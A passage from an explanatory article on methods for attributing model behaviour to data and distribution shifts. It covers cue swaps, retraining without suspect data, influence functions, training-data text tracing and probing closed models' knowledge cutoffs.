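One test of the method used an intensive-care model trained in the American Midwest and tested in the South. Some older patients had been removed from the training data to create a known problem. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss in performance to age, and adding older patients back to the training data reduced that loss by 36.6%. The two figures need not match, but the improvement is better evidence than the attribution alone that the missing patients contributed to the loss.

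In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of scanners and annotators on model performance, using brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis. When they switched annotators, their method attributed 7.4 percentage points of the lost overlap between model and human outlines to annotation and 1.6 to the images. When they switched hospitals, it attributed 6.5 points to the images and 2.6 to annotation. The method attributed more of the loss to the right cause both times, but the results varied so much between comparisons that each standard deviation was larger than its average.

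Even a perfect split would not identify the institution responsible, because a new coding rule or a new treatment could each change the relation between inputs and labels. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) narrows the search by looking for the smallest set of inputs whose relation to the label has to change to recover the lost performance. If that set were a single blood test, the hospital would know to ask the laboratory that runs it.

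### Changing one cue

The tests so far rely on changes that happened for other reasons. In a cue swap, the researcher changes only the cue, as with the left-right markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. If the output changes, the model must be using the cue.

*EHR2Trace* (2026) tests how a recording rule affects a trained model. It builds histories of the same 131,007 hospital patients under three rules for dating entries, one of which includes an entry only once it would have been available to staff. It then trains a model under each rule and tests each model under all three. The patients and outcomes are identical, so only the rule can explain a difference in performance. Testing a model under a different rule from the one used in training lowered its AUROC, in one case to 0.721. A hospital could run this test before changing how it time-stamps entries.

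*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) gave language models two versions of a Wikipedia page and changed only the stated collection dates. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the newer version's answer 52.6% of the time when that version's date matched the question, and 3.5% of the time when the older version's date did. A wrong time stamp in a database could therefore lead a model to the wrong answer even if the model has the text it needs.

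Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested whether a date alone brings out what a model has learned about a period. Fifteen models received economic figures for a given month and made forecasts, with the date shown, hidden or replaced by one 66 months away. Jia measured

G = share of pessimistic forecasts in crisis months − share in calm months.

The effect of the date is G with the date added minus G with the date hidden. This effect was significant in all six models of the 2026 generation, four of five from 2025 and none of the three measurable models from 2024. When the date was false, many forecasts followed the story of the false period, even though the figures came from another time. These results show that newer models use the date, but Jia could not identify which part of their training caused this.

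A change in a model's answers does not always mean a change in its knowledge. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) altered only the date in the instructions to a small Llama model and examined 41 answers that were no longer correct. It found that 61% were refusals and only 24% were wrong answers. A model can also accept a new date but keep its old pattern. When Van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was a different year, the models gave that year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but their choice of verb tense matched it only 1.7% of the time.

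### Retraining without the suspect data

A cue swap shows what a trained model uses, but not which training data taught it. For that, the best test is to train the model again without the suspect data. If B(D) is some measure of behaviour after training on dataset D, the effect of a suspect part S is

effect of S = B(D) − B(D without S).

A third model, trained after removing a random sample of the same size, serves as a control, as in the tests suggested earlier for deleted tweets and machine-written pages. Models trained on identical data can differ by chance, so each version should be trained several times.

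Cheng's group compared existing Pythia models trained on the Pile with and without deduplication, which removed the repeated copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. In the models trained on the deduplicated data, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the older copies in the web crawls. This is the strongest evidence that the number of copies determines the effective cutoff, but the test is imperfect because deduplication also removed other repeated text.

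### Influence estimates and text tracing

Retraining a large model for every suspicion would cost far too much. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. If a training set has n examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test case q by about

(1/n) × g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z.

The gradients g_q and g_z measure how the losses on q and z respond to small changes in the model's parameters. H describes the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how far the parameters move when an example is removed from the training data. A positive result means the example helped with the test case.

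The glucose example shows how the approximation works. Suppose a model predicts the average of ten readings, nine of 180 and one of 10 that a laboratory recorded in the wrong unit. The average is 163. For this model, the estimated change from removing a reading is its distance below the average divided by ten, so the estimate is that removing the 10 raises the prediction by 15.3, to 178.3. The actual average without it is 180, so the estimate is close, but in a large neural network H is too big to compute exactly, and the approximations are much less accurate.

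Influence estimates for single documents can also understate the effect of duplicates. Removing one of the ten copies of the Adam Sandler article would change almost nothing because nine others remain, so each copy could appear unimportant even though the ten together matter. A process shift usually affects thousands of records, so it is more useful to estimate the influence of the whole group.

Text tracing is simpler. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, searches their training data for long word sequences that also appear in an answer and displays the documents that contain them. Someone investigating "vegetative electron microscopy" in an OLMo model could quickly check whether the phrase was in the training data and see which papers and web pages contained it.

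Finding a matching passage in the training data does not prove that it caused the answer. The model may have learned the same words from another copy, or put together a common phrase from many sources. It may not need an exact copy at all. A paper by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, cited in *FlexOlmo* (2025), is titled *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*. To establish the cause, researchers would have to remove the passage and its near-copies, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes.

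The lack of a match also proves little. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) searched open training sets for edited Wikipedia paragraphs and found under 9% of them word for word. An exact search would miss copies with different footnote numbers, and Cheng's group found that such copies are common.

One possible control is text that the model cannot have seen. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) collected 10,000 Wikipedia pages created after OLMo 2's training data ended. If the model completes these as readily as older pages, its completions of the older pages are not evidence of memorisation. This control is imperfect because some new pages are deleted articles that editors have restored, and others follow a template the model has seen many times.

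### When the training data are closed

Outsiders can't search or remove data that a company keeps secret, and they often don't know its cutoff date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined. A single date can also mislead, as with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which used pretraining data up to September 2025 and post-training data up to May 2026.

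Dated questions and cue swaps still work, because they need only the model's answers. Jia's full set of tests cost $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model. But the results depend on how a company runs the model. For one model, Jia's estimate of the date's effect was not stable when the same weights ran at a different numerical precision. So if an outsider finds a change between January and June, the company may have changed its servers rather than its training data.

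Successive versions of closed models can show roughly when a source entered the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked 12 models released between 2022 and 2026 to name past challenges from Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. Earlier models could not, and the knowledge appeared within a window of about nine months. The timing alone does not explain the change, because the companies could have added a new source, loosened a filter or built larger models that remember more.

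The nearest substitute for retraining a closed model is to retrain an open one. Waight's group did this when it added Chinese state media to Llama 2. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a newer open model whose training data is also open and comes mostly from 104 Common Crawl snapshots made between 2013 and 2024. Researchers could remove the old Wikipedia copies from this data, retrain a small version of the model and see whether its effective cutoff moves. If it did, that would show that old copies are enough to cause the gap, but a closed model could have the same gap for another reason. A company could settle much of the question without releasing any text by publishing how many copies of Wikipedia pages from each year its training set contains.
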